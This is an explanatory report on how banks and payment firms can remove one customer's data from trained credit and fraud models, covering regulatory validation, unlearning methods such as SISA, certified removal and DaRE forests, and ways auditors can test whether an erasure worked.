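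Other parts of the principles can conflict with erasure. Validators have to judge whether the development data are complete and representative of the customers the model will score, and every erasure makes the data slightly less complete. One request hardly matters, but if people who defaulted ask for erasure more often than people who repaid, the remaining data will understate the risk, as they did when the leaf went from 10% to 8.2%. A validator would be right to object to a model built on such data, even if the bank had followed privacy law.

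In the EU, the Capital Requirements Regulation legally requires banks that calculate capital with their own models to validate those models regularly and review their estimates at least once a year. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The regulation also generally requires at least five years of history for estimates of retail default. A bank can meet this requirement without any particular borrower's data, but the rule gives it a legal reason to keep old loans in its training data.

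### Rerunning the training

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to document each model well enough that an outside expert could reproduce its estimates. This is the closest thing in the British and American texts to a test of whether a record has been erased. A validator who runs the documented training code on the 49 borrowers left in the leaf will get 8.2%. If the model in use gives 10%, something in it doesn't come from the current data.

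The validator would probably run the code on a saved copy of the training file, since the live table changes whenever customers join or correct their details. The saved copy still has 50 borrowers, so the code gives 10%, which matches the model in use, and the model passes. To check the erasure, the validator would have to remove everyone who has been granted erasure since the copy was saved and run the code on the remaining rows. The saved copy is also a problem because it still holds the row that the bank told the borrower it had erased. If the bank deletes that row from the copy too, it can no longer reproduce the old model exactly, but it can still produce the new model and check that the new model is the one making decisions.

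The US agencies want "effective challenge" from independent experts, which gives validators the standing to demand the training file and insist on a refit. The agencies say that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on how the bank arranges its departments, while the British authority expects validators and developers to have separate reporting lines. In both countries, the validators work for the bank or are paid by it. They can catch a developer who forgot to refit a model, but a borrower who doubts the bank's word cannot call on them to check.

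A validator also has to know which models to rerun. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, and in Britain the inventory should show how the models depend on one another. Suppose the defaulter's record helped to train a fraud model, and the credit model takes the fraud score as an input. Even if the bank refitted the credit model without her row, her record would still influence it through the fraud score. A validator could find that connection in the inventory. But the British authority's list of information for the inventory, which includes each model's purpose, limitations and validation findings, doesn't include the version of the data used to train it. A bank that wanted to trace erasures would have to add that itself.

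Models that a bank buys from a vendor are harder to check. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methods. They still advise the bank to understand the vendor's development data and to compare the model's predictions with the bank's own results. Neither step would let the bank rerun the training. If a credit-reporting agency trained a score on the defaulter's record, a bank using the score can only ask the agency what it did.

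### Generative AI in banks

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap that the April guidance left for generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. It published a framework for its examiners that covers these systems in lending, fraud detection and other uses, and calls them "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists retention and deletion among the privacy matters that a bank might consider for each use, and again when the model, the provider or the data change. It also mentions data that the system itself creates, including logs, synthetic data and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a piece of text or a record. Including this data is useful for erasure, because a customer's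 details could survive in any of these forms after the bank deletes the original. But the framework creates no requirements for banks, and a bank could consider deletion without testing whether it worked.

There is also pressure to make validation lighter. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) covers meetings with regulated firms in late 2025, where traditional validation methods and cautious risk departments came up as reasons firms were slow to adopt AI. A bank that already thinks validation takes too long would be reluctant to add a check for erased data.

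### What happens to old data

Neither the American guidance nor the British principles describe how to verify that a person's data have been removed from a model. They do describe redevelopment, in which a bank builds a new version of a model, typically because the old one has become less accurate. Some firms also refit their models regularly, as Ant International does with the boosted trees in its fraud system. Either process may remove an old record from the model without anyone intending it.

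Whether redeveloping a model removes a borrower's record depends on which years of loans the lender uses. Suppose a borrower took out a loan in 2021 and defaulted, and the lender trained its model in 2025 on loans from 2020 to 2023. If the lender builds the next version in 2028 on loans from 2022 onwards, the training data will exclude her record even if the lender ignored her erasure request. If it uses loans from 2021 onwards, the data will exclude her record only if the lender deleted it. A lender that relies on redevelopment should therefore be able to say when it will next rebuild the model and which records it will use. Until then, her record continues to affect other people's scores, possibly for years if the model stays accurate.

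A bank may also keep the old model after replacing it. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants retired models to stay in the inventory, and notes that a bank may use one as a "challenger", a second model whose output it compares with that of the model in use. Validators could then judge the new tree's prediction of 8.2% for the defaulter's leaf against the 10% that the retired tree still predicts.

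## How can one person's data be removed from a trained model?

A lender can remove the defaulter's influence by retraining its model without her row, or it can use a shortcut that adjusts the existing model. Researchers have worked on such shortcuts since at least 2000 to avoid repeated retraining. A lender with an ordinary credit model can usually just retrain it, so the shortcuts matter more for large fraud models. Most shortcuts are faster than retraining but reduce accuracy, need more storage or make removal less certain.

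### Retraining from scratch

To retrain, the lender deletes the row, runs the same training code on the remaining data and deploys the new model. It also has to recompute any values it calculated from the old data before training. For example, if it fills in missing incomes with the average income of past borrowers, it has to recalculate that average without the defaulter's income.

Retraining on a typical credit dataset takes very little computing time. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, timed it on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset about borrowers in financial distress. After deleting 5% of the 96,215 training records, they retrained a model of 100 boosted trees in 0.113 seconds on a desktop computer. Retraining a small neural network took 52.5 seconds.

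Staff time probably costs the lender more, because someone may have to validate and approve each new model. The lender can reduce this cost by batching requests. The GDPR normally gives a firm a month to respond to a request, so refitting the model monthly might be enough.

Retraining can also leak the fact that the borrower wanted erased. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) points out that someone with access to the model before and after retraining may be able to infer the deleted data. Suppose a loan broker knows that only the borrower's record was removed, and sees the prediction for her leaf fall from 10% to 8.2%. He can conclude that she defaulted, because removing someone who had repaid would have raised the prediction. Batching makes this harder because several people's records are removed at once.

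### Splitting the training data

The 2019 paper *Machine Unlearning* introduced a way to retrain only part of a model. Its method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), has four steps:

1. The lender divides its past borrowers at random into separate groups, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. To score an applicant, it combines the models' predictions, for example by averaging them.
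4. When a borrower asks for erasure, it retrains only the model whose shard contained her row.

Suppose a lender has 300,000 past borrowers in 10 shards. One request means retraining on 29,999 records instead of 299,999, a tenth of the work. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because they land in different shards. If the lender collects $K$ requests and handles them together, with $N$ records in $S$ shards, it can expect to retrain on

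$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right)-K$$

records. The part in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one of the requests falls in a given shard. With 10 requests, the lender retrains on about 195,000 records, and with 30 requests on about 287,000, which is almost the whole dataset. This fits the paper's finding that the gains run out at about three requests per shard.

Slicing shortens retraining a little further. The lender feeds each shard into its model one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before each one. To remove a borrower, it goes back to the copy saved before her slice and retrains from there without her data. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average. Slicing doesn't help with decision trees, because the questions in a tree depend on all the data, so the lender has to rebuild the tree whenever it adds a slice.

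In the original tests, SISA with 20 shards handled eight deletions from a dataset of 250,000 shoppers 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On the credit data, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues found that SISA with five shards took 0.661 seconds, about six times as long as retraining the boosted trees from scratch. Their test put SISA at a disadvantage, because they deleted about 4,800 random records at once and so had to retrain every shard. A lender would rarely get that many requests together, but even if SISA handled a single request ten times faster than full retraining, the lender would save only a tenth of a second.

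Sharding also works poorly for fraud data because fraud is rare. Brophy and Lowd's *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2020) used a dataset of 284,807 card transactions, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. With 20 shards, each model would have fewer than 30 frauds to learn from.

### Adjusting a logistic regression

For logistic regression, the lender can estimate how the weights would change without the borrower's data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) does this with a Newton step, which is one step of a standard method for finding the minimum of a function.

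The leaf example shows how this works for the simplest logistic regression, which has no inputs and only the constant $b_0$. Fitted to the 50 borrowers in the leaf, it predicts a 10% chance of default, so $b_0 = \log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.20. Each borrower pulls the constant up or down by the difference between her outcome and the prediction. The 5 defaulters each pull it up by 0.9 and the 45 others each pull it down by 0.1, so the pulls in each direction total 4.5 and cancel out.

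Once the lender removes one defaulter, the downward pull is too strong by 0.9. To estimate the new balance, the lender divides 0.9 by the rate at which the total pull changes as the constant moves, which is 49 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.41. This gives a step of 0.204, which lowers the constant to about −2.40 and the prediction to 8.31%. Retraining would give 4/49, or 8.16%. A second step of the same kind also gives 8.16%.

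With many inputs, the formula is

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $w^*$ holds the old weights and $w^-$ the new ones. $\Delta$ is the slope of the removed record's share of the training error (−0.9 in the example), and $H$ is the Hessian, a table that describes how the slopes for the remaining records change as the weights move (4.41 in the example). Guo and colleagues' model also has a penalty on large weights, which adds a term to both.

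The lender can compute most of $H$ in advance, so the slowest step at removal is inverting it, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of inputs. On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, a removal took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for retraining.

The step is less accurate when the lender removes many records at once. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) compares one step with two as the numbers of inputs and deleted records grow. A scorecard with 20 inputs and 300,000 borrowers is far from the difficult cases, so one step would bring it very close to the reference model.

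### Certified removal

Even a small error can reveal information about the removed borrower. Someone who knew the other 49 records could work out that the prediction should be 8.16%, see that it is 8.31%, and conclude that the lender had removed a defaulter. To hide the error, Guo and colleagues add random noise when they first train the model, which shifts the weights by an unpredictable amount.

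With enough noise, they can prove a guarantee like the one that Yoon and colleagues set out. Its strict form, for a removal method $M$, is

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

$D$ is the training data, $x$ is the borrower's record and $A$ is the training procedure, including its noise. The top of the fraction is the probability of getting a model in the set $T$ by training on all of $D$ and then removing $x$, and the bottom is the probability of getting one by training without $x$. The bound has to hold for every set $T$, every dataset and every record. A looser version adds $\delta$, a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails.

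The strength of the guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the models produced by removal and by retraining are statistically indistinguishable. Guo and colleagues often set it to 1, which allows the removal method to produce a certain kind of model up to 2.7 times as often as retraining would, for example 27% of the time instead of 10%. An auditor should therefore ask for the value of $\varepsilon$ before accepting a certificate.

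Each of these adjustments leaves some error, and the lender adds up the bounds on these errors. When the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the lender has to retrain the model from scratch. More noise allows more removals but makes the model less accurate. In a test on photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues could remove more than 10,000 images before retraining, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Removing an unusual record adds more to the total, because the model depends on it more. In a credit model, one example might be the record of a borrower with a high income and several defaults.

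This method adds noise during training, so a lender can't use it to certify removals from a scorecard that it trained in the usual way. The noise would also shift every applicant's score slightly at random, which could be awkward to explain to someone just below the cut-off.

A more recent method by He and colleagues tries to reduce the loss of accuracy. It estimates how much each record helps the model, then removes harmful records fully but helpful ones only in part. It still adds noise to get a certificate. The resulting models predict better than retrained ones in their tests, but the method removes less of the influence of the people whose data are most useful, and those people have the same right to erasure as anyone else.

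*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) presents an update that needs only a sample of the remaining data. The update is designed to correct bias, so a bank could use a method like this to correct a batch of wrong fraud labels. It would be a poor choice for an erasure request, because the result may still depend on the deleted records. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of open problems, concludes that researchers still poorly understand how accurate most unlearning methods are and whether they can be certified.

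### Why trees are harder

A Newton step works because the weights of a logistic regression move smoothly when a record leaves. A decision tree can change abruptly. At each point, the training code compares possible questions and picks the one that best separates defaulters from the rest. One common measure is Gini impurity, which for two groups is

$$\frac{n_1}{n}\,2p_1(1-p_1)+\frac{n_2}{n}\,2p_2(1-p_2),$$

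where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $n$ is their total and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their default rates. Lower is better.

Suppose 100 borrowers, 20 of whom defaulted, reach a certain point in the tree. The code can split them by whether they recently missed a payment, which gives a group of 30 with 12 defaulters and a group of 70 with 8. Or it can split them by whether they use most of their available card credit, which gives a group of 40 with 14 defaulters and a group of 60 with 6. One defaulter, who had missed a payment but had low card use, then asks for their data to be erased.

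| Question | Impurity with her record | Impurity without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment? | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| High card use? | 0.290 | 0.276 |

Removing her record changes a question in the tree from missed payments to card use. This divides the borrowers into different groups, so the lender has to rebuild every question and prediction below that point.

Brophy and Lowd designed DaRE forests to handle such changes exactly. A random forest trains many trees separately and averages their predictions. In a DaRE forest, each tree stores the counts needed to recompute the impurity of a limited number of possible questions. To delete a borrower's record, the software updates the counts along the record's path and checks whether a different question now gives the lowest impurity. If so, it rebuilds only the part of the tree below that question, using lists of training records stored in the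 leaves. Rebuilding near the top takes the most computation, so the top layers can use randomly chosen questions, which seldom need to change.

The resulting forest has the same probability distribution as a retrained one, which is certified removal with $\varepsilon = 0$. Across 14 datasets, the version without random questions was on average 257 times faster than retraining. When Brophy and Lowd repeatedly picked the most disruptive of 1,000 records to delete, it was 52 times faster. On their largest dataset, with 11 million records, retraining took 1.3 hours. A version with some random questions took 0.283 seconds per deletion, and its error rate was 0.5 percentage points higher.

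This speed requires a lot of memory. For the card-fraud data, an ordinary random forest took up 7 megabytes and the DaRE forest took up 567, mostly because its leaves store lists of training records. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) also found DaRE promising for privacy compliance but computationally demanding.

*HedgeCut* (2021) cut deletion time further, to about 100 microseconds, with accuracy similar to that of random forests on five datasets. It finds questions that a few deletions could overturn and prepares the alternative branches in advance. In the example, it would store one branch for missed payments and another for card use, and switch between them when the defaulter's record was deleted. But as Brophy and Lowd note, it works only for one highly randomised type of tree and assumes that very few people will ask for erasure. *DynFrs* (2024) uses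 each record in only a small share of the trees, so deleting one leaves most of the forest unchanged.

### Boosted trees

These methods are less useful to lenders than they sound, because lenders often use boosted trees. In a boosted model, a change in one tree affects all the later ones, whereas the trees in a random forest don't affect each other.

*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes software that updates boosted models without retraining them in full. The software goes through the trees in order. In each one, it subtracts the deleted records from stored totals, checks whether each question is still the best, rebuilds any branch whose question has changed, and updates the predictions in the leaves.

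To save time, the software updates the remaining borrowers' error figures only when it has to rebuild a branch, and it keeps some questions that are no longer quite the best. The updated model is therefore close but not identical to the reference model. An older method, DeltaBoost, trains the trees on separate parts of the data so that they depend less on each other. Lin and colleagues say this may make the model less accurate.

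By Lin and colleagues' rule, if the lender removes a fraction $\lambda$ of the records, the best question should remain the best when its gain, or reduction in error, is more than $1/(1-\lambda)$ times the runner-up's. For one borrower in 100, that is a margin of about 1%. The rule can only describe typical deletions. In the example above, the gain from the question about missed payments was 14% larger than the runner-up's, but deleting one particular defaulter still changed which question was best.

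*FUTURE* (2025) offers a more general method, for any tree-based model, that learns how to change the model for each removal request. *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) recommends approximate methods for large models where exact removal may be impractical, and acknowledges that the removal may be imperfect. A payment firm with billions of transactions might have reason to accept that, but a lender that can retrain its boosted trees in a tenth of a second has little.

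### Accounts in a network

Payment firms have a further problem when their fraud models use the links between accounts. These models, called graph neural networks, treat each account as a point and each payment as a line between two points. The model scores each account using that account's details and those of the accounts it deals with, so one person's data also affects other accounts' scores.

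Suppose one of a model's inputs for a shop is the share of its customers who have had a payment reversed for fraud. If one of the shop's four customers has had such a reversal, the input is 25%. Erasing that customer's account lowers the input to zero, which changes what the model should learn from the shop's data, even though the shop made no request. If the firm deletes only the customer's own row and retrains, the new model still learns from the old 25%, which reflects her reversed payment.

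Many of these models combine information in two rounds, so an account's details also reach the neighbours of its neighbours. If every account deals with 50 others, one deletion could affect the inputs of up to 2,500 accounts. The firm would need to remove the account and its payments from the network and recompute the affected accounts' inputs before retraining. Sharding is difficult here too, because dividing the network cuts the payments between shards, and the model needs those payments to find fraud rings.

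Even then, some information may remain. If investigators flagged the shop as fraudulent because of its dealings with the erased customer, the flag is now part of the shop's record. The payments are part of the shop's history as well as hers, and anti-money-laundering law may require the firm to keep them. According to Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, almost all research on unlearning assumes, often implicitly, that nobody knows of any dependence between the deleted data and the rest. That assumption clearly fails for a payment network, and it can also fail for an ordinary credit model that uses, say, the default rate in an applicant's postcode.

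### Training on anonymised data first

In 2025, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues proposed efficient unlearning with privacy guarantees (EUPG), a method that lets a model keep what it learned from an anonymised version of a record, rather than trying to remove influence. They argue that data protection law permits this because it lets a firm anonymise personal data instead of deleting them.

The lender first makes an anonymised copy of its training data. It can, for example, put similar borrowers into groups of at least 30 and shuffle their details within each group, so that the chance of correctly linking a person to their record is at most 1 in 30. The lender trains a base model on this copy, then trains it a little further on the original data to make it more accurate. When someone asks for erasure, the lender discards the further-trained model and repeats the further training from the base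 model, without that person's row.

On the credit data, this took 0.048 seconds for boosted trees, less than half the time of full retraining. For the neural network, it took 5.6 seconds instead of 52.5, after a one-time preparation of about 80 seconds. Accuracy fell only slightly. The boosted trees ranked a borrower in distress as riskier than one who was not 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.7% after full retraining.

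The main objection is that the borrower still influences the model through the anonymised copy. EUPG can also use differential privacy, a stricter protection that adds noise, but *Machine Unlearning* raised the same objection to it in 2019. Differential privacy limits each record's contribution but never reduces it to zero, which forgetting the record would require.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues left the outcome column unchanged in their tests. If a lender did the same, the borrower's default would still count against new applicants until the further training corrected it. The correction is limited for boosted trees because the further training doesn't change the base model's questions.

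EUPG could still satisfy the EDPB's test for anonymous models, since a model can pass that test even if a person's data influence it. The lender would have to show that the anonymisation was sound, and it should avoid telling the borrower that her data no longer affect the model.

### What happens to other customers

Erasing one person's data can break a promise to another. Lenders often tell declined applicants what they could change to gain approval. Suppose a lender declines everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 9%, and an applicant lands in a leaf with a 10% prediction. The lender tells her that she would be approved if she reduced her card use, because she would then move to a leaf where 5 of 57 past borrowers defaulted, or 8.8%. While she pays down her cards, two people in that leaf who had repaid their loans ask for erasure. After the lender retrains the model, the leaf's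 prediction rises to 5/55, or 9.1%, and the lender declines her again even though she followed its advice.

Pawelczyk and colleagues studied this conflict in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022). They found that removing as few as two training records could invalidate up to 95% of the advice from popular methods. They searched for the most damaging records, so ordinary deletion requests would usually do much less harm. Still, a lender can't assume that a large dataset makes a few deletions harmless.

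Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten*, developed a way to give advice that remains valid after a limited number of deletions. This generally means asking the applicant to do more. In the example, the lender might recommend changes that would bring her prediction down to 8% instead of 8.8%, so that the advice would still hold after a few erasures, but these changes might take her longer. The lender could instead honour its original advice for a fixed period and accept a few applicants whom the new model would decline.

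The lender may also need the old model to explain past decisions. An applicant whom that model declined last month may ask how it reached its result, and EU law may entitle her to an answer. The lender can answer accurately only if it still has the old model or a detailed record of how that model scored her. But keeping the old model also preserves the defaulter's influence in it. The lender could store that model separately, use it only to answer such questions, and delete it once applicants can no longer challenge its decisions.

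## What tests can show that a person's data no longer affects a model?

Suppose a lender tells a borrower who defaulted that it has removed her record from its credit model, and she asks an auditor to check. With the training data and the code, the auditor can train a reference model without her record and compare it with the lender's model. An auditor who can only submit applications and read the scores has to look for her record's effect on those scores, which is usually very small.

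### Comparing the model with its reference

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the person's row, which a bank's own validators could do. When training involves no chance, or the bank has recorded its random settings, the retrained model should be identical to the one in use if the erasure worked.

The auditor needs exact predictions for this. Suppose the defaulter was one of 5,000 borrowers in her leaf, and removing her lowers the prediction from 10% to 9.98%. If the lender's scores rise 20 points for each doubling of the odds, removing her changes the score by about 0.06 of a point before rounding. If the lender reports only whole points, the reported score will almost certainly be the same whether or not it removed her.

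Randomness in training makes the comparison harder. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, point out that comparing two neural networks' weights reveals little, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. The auditor can instead compare predictions over many training runs. But if the prediction for one applicant typically varies by 0.5 percentage points between runs, detecting a shift of 0.02 percentage points would take roughly 10,000 runs with the defaulter's record and 10,000 without it. Fixing the random settings takes much less computation.

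*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions based on a retrained model generally cannot be audited, and proposes a statistical test on outputs instead. The objection is fair for a large language model but weak for boosted trees that a lender can retrain in a tenth of a second.

Even an exact match shows only that the model can be reproduced from the file and code that the auditor received. If the defaulter has a second row under an old customer number, the rerun will include it and the models will still match. The auditor therefore has to search the file for any record of her, not only for the row that the lender deleted.

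### Membership inference

A membership inference test can work with much less access. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on, so the tester checks how well the model predicts a borrower's actual outcome and uses that to guess whether her record was in the training data.

Two rates describe how good the guesses are. Suppose a tester has 1,000 records that a lender trained on and then removed, and 1,000 that it never used. The test flags 300 of the removed records, a true positive rate of 30%, and 10 of the unused ones, a false positive rate of 1%. It classifies 64.5% of the 2,000 records correctly. A test that flagged 645 removed records and 355 unused ones would be equally accurate, but an auditor could hardly use it to accuse a lender, because it wrongly flags more than a third of the unused records.

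Certified removal limits what any such test can achieve. The guarantee bounds how much more likely any set of models is after removal than after retraining, and the models that make a test raise a flag are one such set. With $\delta$ at zero, this gives

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a test with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most about 1.1% of removed records. In the example, that means about 11 of the 1,000 removed records on average, compared with 10 false alarms among the unused ones.

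An auditor can also use the inequality to disprove a claim. If a test with a 1% false positive rate detects 5% of removed records, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\log 5$, or about 1.6. That result would disprove a lender's claim that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.1.

A test that finds no trace of a person's data proves much less, because a better test might find one. The data may also never have had a detectable effect on the model. In a leaf of 5,000 borrowers, a membership test would probably miss the defaulter's record even if the lender had ignored her erasure request.

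### Average-case and record-by-record tests

Researchers who develop unlearning methods often test them by applying the same rule to every record. Hayes and colleagues showed that such tests can make removal look much more successful than it is.

Suppose one borrower defaulted after many missed payments, and the model gives her a 40% chance of default whether or not it trained on her record. Another defaulted despite a high income and a clean file. Models that never used his record give him a 3% chance of default, and models that learned it and then removed it imperfectly give him 6%. A tester who flags every defaulter with a prediction above 30% will wrongly flag the woman and miss the man. The tester can detect the imperfect removal by comparing the man's 6% with the 3% he gets from models that never used his record.

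To find out how models usually respond to each record, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of a 50,000-image dataset. They made each classifier unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images. For each image they tested, they could compare 128 models that had unlearned it with 128 that had never trained on it.

Against the two best unlearning methods, the average-case test was right less than 55% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The record-by-record test's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. For example, if the average-case test scored 54%, the record-by-record test would score between 58% and 62%.

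They also fine-tuned a language model, PaLM 2, until it had memorised 300 invented examples, some containing private facts such as a named person's salary. After one common unlearning method, the record-by-record test was still right at least 80% of the time, except on strings of random characters. Unlearning for longer sometimes backfired, because the model's error on a removed example grew large enough to show that the example had been removed.

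Two of the image methods also made more than half of the remaining training records easier to identify. A lender that used a method like this to fulfil one customer's erasure request could make other customers' records easier to identify.

The record-by-record test can also miss remaining influence, because it assumes that predictions follow a bell curve, which isn't true for some unlearning methods. It also requires the training code, similar data and enough computing power to train hundreds of models. Training 256 sets of boosted trees on the credit data from the previous section would take about half a minute, but an auditor with that much access could build the reference model instead. For a fraud model with 7 billion parameters, the auditor probably couldn't afford either test.

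### Measuring ε with a test

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) adapted record-by-record tests to check certificates. Their auditor picks half of a pool of candidate records at random, trains a model on them and the rest of the data, and runs the unlearning method to remove them. It then guesses from the resulting model which candidates it had used. If it guesses right more often than a given $\varepsilon$ allows, it rejects that value with 95% confidence.

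The auditor's results separated methods with a valid mathematical guarantee from those without one. On an image classifier, just training further on the remaining data gave a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of more than 80. An $\varepsilon$ of 5 already lets a test with a 1% false positive rate catch almost every removed record. Two certified methods had very small lower bounds.

The worst result, 142.5, came from a Newton-style update, a kind of shortcut that works well for logistic regression. Its certificate assumes that the training error has a simple bowl shape, which is true of logistic regression but not of neural networks, so a payment firm that applied the method to a neural fraud model could not rely on the certificate.

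Passing this audit is weak evidence that a person's data no longer affects the model. The audit gave one certified method a bound near zero even with $\varepsilon$ set to 100,000, which guarantees almost nothing. The audit also evaluates a method by running it many times, so it can't show that the lender used that method on the defaulter's record.

*Verifiability of Unlearning Schemes Through Local Explanation* (Kasrelou, 2025) suggests also checking how the importance of each input shifts around the removed record. A shift shows that the model changed, but the auditor would still need the reference model to know whether it changed by the right amount.

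### Planted marker records

A tester can get a clearer signal by planting unusual records, called markers, before the firm trains its model. Suppose a regulator opens accounts at a payment firm and makes payments in a pattern that no real customer would use, and the firm's investigators label the payments as fraud. After the firm trains its model on these payments, the regulator asks the firm to erase the accounts, then makes ten new payments that vary the pattern.

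If a model that learned the pattern flags 90% of such payments and a model that never saw it flags 5%, the regulator can conclude that the accounts still affect the firm's model when it flags at least five of ten test payments. Assuming the ten results are independent, the chance of wrongly accusing an honest firm is less than 2 in 10,000, and so is the chance of missing a firm that did nothing. Ordinary records rarely allow this much certainty because they change the model very little.

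The regulator needs only accounts and the model's decisions, but has to plant the markers before the model is trained. Markers therefore can't help a borrower who wants to know about a model that already exists. They are also awkward to use in lending, because each marker would have to be a loan with a repayment history.

Ordinary records may still be detectable after unlearning even when markers are not. In Hayes and colleagues' language-model test, the random strings were nearly undetectable after two rounds of unlearning, but the private facts were still easy to detect. An auditor who had planted random strings might have concluded that the private facts were gone too. A dishonest provider can also defeat some tests, including some that rely on markers.

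### Why the auditor has to examine the procedure

An auditor can't verify removal from a finished model alone because, as Thudi and colleagues showed, different data can produce the same parameters. A firm that can choose the data can pick whichever data would justify the parameters it already has. For a scorecard, the auditor can prevent this by fixing the file of remaining borrowers. If training involves no chance, the lender's procedure produces only one model from that file, and the defaulter has no influence on a model identical to it. The auditor therefore needs the data and the procedure as well as the parameters.

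Thudi and colleagues could forge a neural network's training log because different batches of records can change the network's weights in nearly the same way. A network usually learns in small steps, each based on the average of a batch, and the log lists the batches and the weights after each step. If the updates from single records have variance $\sigma^2$, the average over a batch of $b$ records has variance $\sigma^2/b$. Large batches therefore produce very similar steps, which makes a close substitute batch easy to find. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000, the best substitutes led to weights that differed by about one-millionth.

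Whether an auditor would notice the substitutes depends on how much error they allow. Repeating a calculation on a graphics chip can give slightly different results because the chip may add numbers in a different order. Thudi and colleagues assumed that the auditor must therefore tolerate some mismatch, but they didn't compare their substitutes with the mismatch that comes from honestly repeating a calculation.

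In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors from honestly repeating training with those from substituting other data. For the same type of digit-recognition network and the same batch size, honest repetition on the same chip changed the weights by about one hundred-millionth, a hundred times less than substituting data did. They also tested networks trained on other images, film reviews and a table of census data. At ordinary numerical precision, replacing whole batches produced a mismatch at least 10,000 times larger than the largest error from honest repetition.

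The results are less reassuring for a single erasure request. Hiding one borrower means replacing only one record in each batch that contained her, which is the hardest case to detect. With low-precision arithmetic, the mismatch this caused was sometimes about as small as the error in an honest log. An auditor who uses a different chip from the lender's also has to allow more error, and so is more likely to accept a false log.

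An auditor can remove much of this doubt by fixing the order of the calculations and using the same hardware and software. When Suliman and colleagues did this, honestly repeating the calculations gave an error of exactly zero. They cite a proof that existing forging methods can't achieve zero error. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that a randomly drawn record has a vanishingly small chance of being a good enough substitute, unless someone has engineered the data.

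These replies show that a training log can be good evidence if the auditor reruns the logged training under strict conditions. The final parameters alone are still not enough, so Thudi and colleagues' main conclusion holds. Ordinary decision trees don't learn from a sequence of small batches, so the argument about batches doesn't apply to them, and the auditor can rerun the whole training.

### Cryptographic proof

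Rerunning the training usually means giving the auditor many borrowers' records. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it lets a firm prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. A lender could use one as follows:

1. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its training file, which commits it to the contents without revealing them.
2. When the defaulter asks for erasure, it trains a new model without her row.
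3. It publishes a proof that the new model came from running the stated code on the fingerprinted file minus that row.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) is a framework of this kind, with defences against two known ways of forging the training record of a neural network.

The proof covers only the calculation, so the fingerprinted file might still contain a second copy of the defaulter's row, or the lender might keep using the old model to make decisions. Thudi and colleagues point out that verifying the computation doesn't stop a firm from running it on substitute data, so someone also has to control where the data came from. They expected verification to be too demanding for ordinary users and suggested that a trusted regulator could do it for them. For a small credit model, it would be simpler to let an auditor bound by confidentiality rerun the training.

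### How often should a regulator check?

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model auditing as a game between a regulator and a firm. The firm chooses $\varepsilon$, where a higher value means weaker removal. Weaker removal keeps the firm's model more accurate but makes a fine more likely. The regulator chooses how many checks to run, pays for each one, and fines the firm if any check fails. In the main version, neither knows the other's choice.

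The firm's loss of accuracy is $G\eta^2/\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the share of the training data it has to delete and $G$ depends on the model. With $m$ checks, the chance of detection is

$$1-\xi^m e^{-m\varepsilon},$$

where $\xi$ is 1 minus the false positive rate and $\delta$, so it is usually close to 1.

Lin and colleagues assume that the regulator knows $G$ and $\eta$, has the best possible test and runs independent checks. The independence assumption is doubtful, as they acknowledge, because repeated tests on one model may produce the same errors. They also assume that the firm can't afford to retrain from scratch, but most lenders can do so at little cost and reach an $\varepsilon$ of zero.

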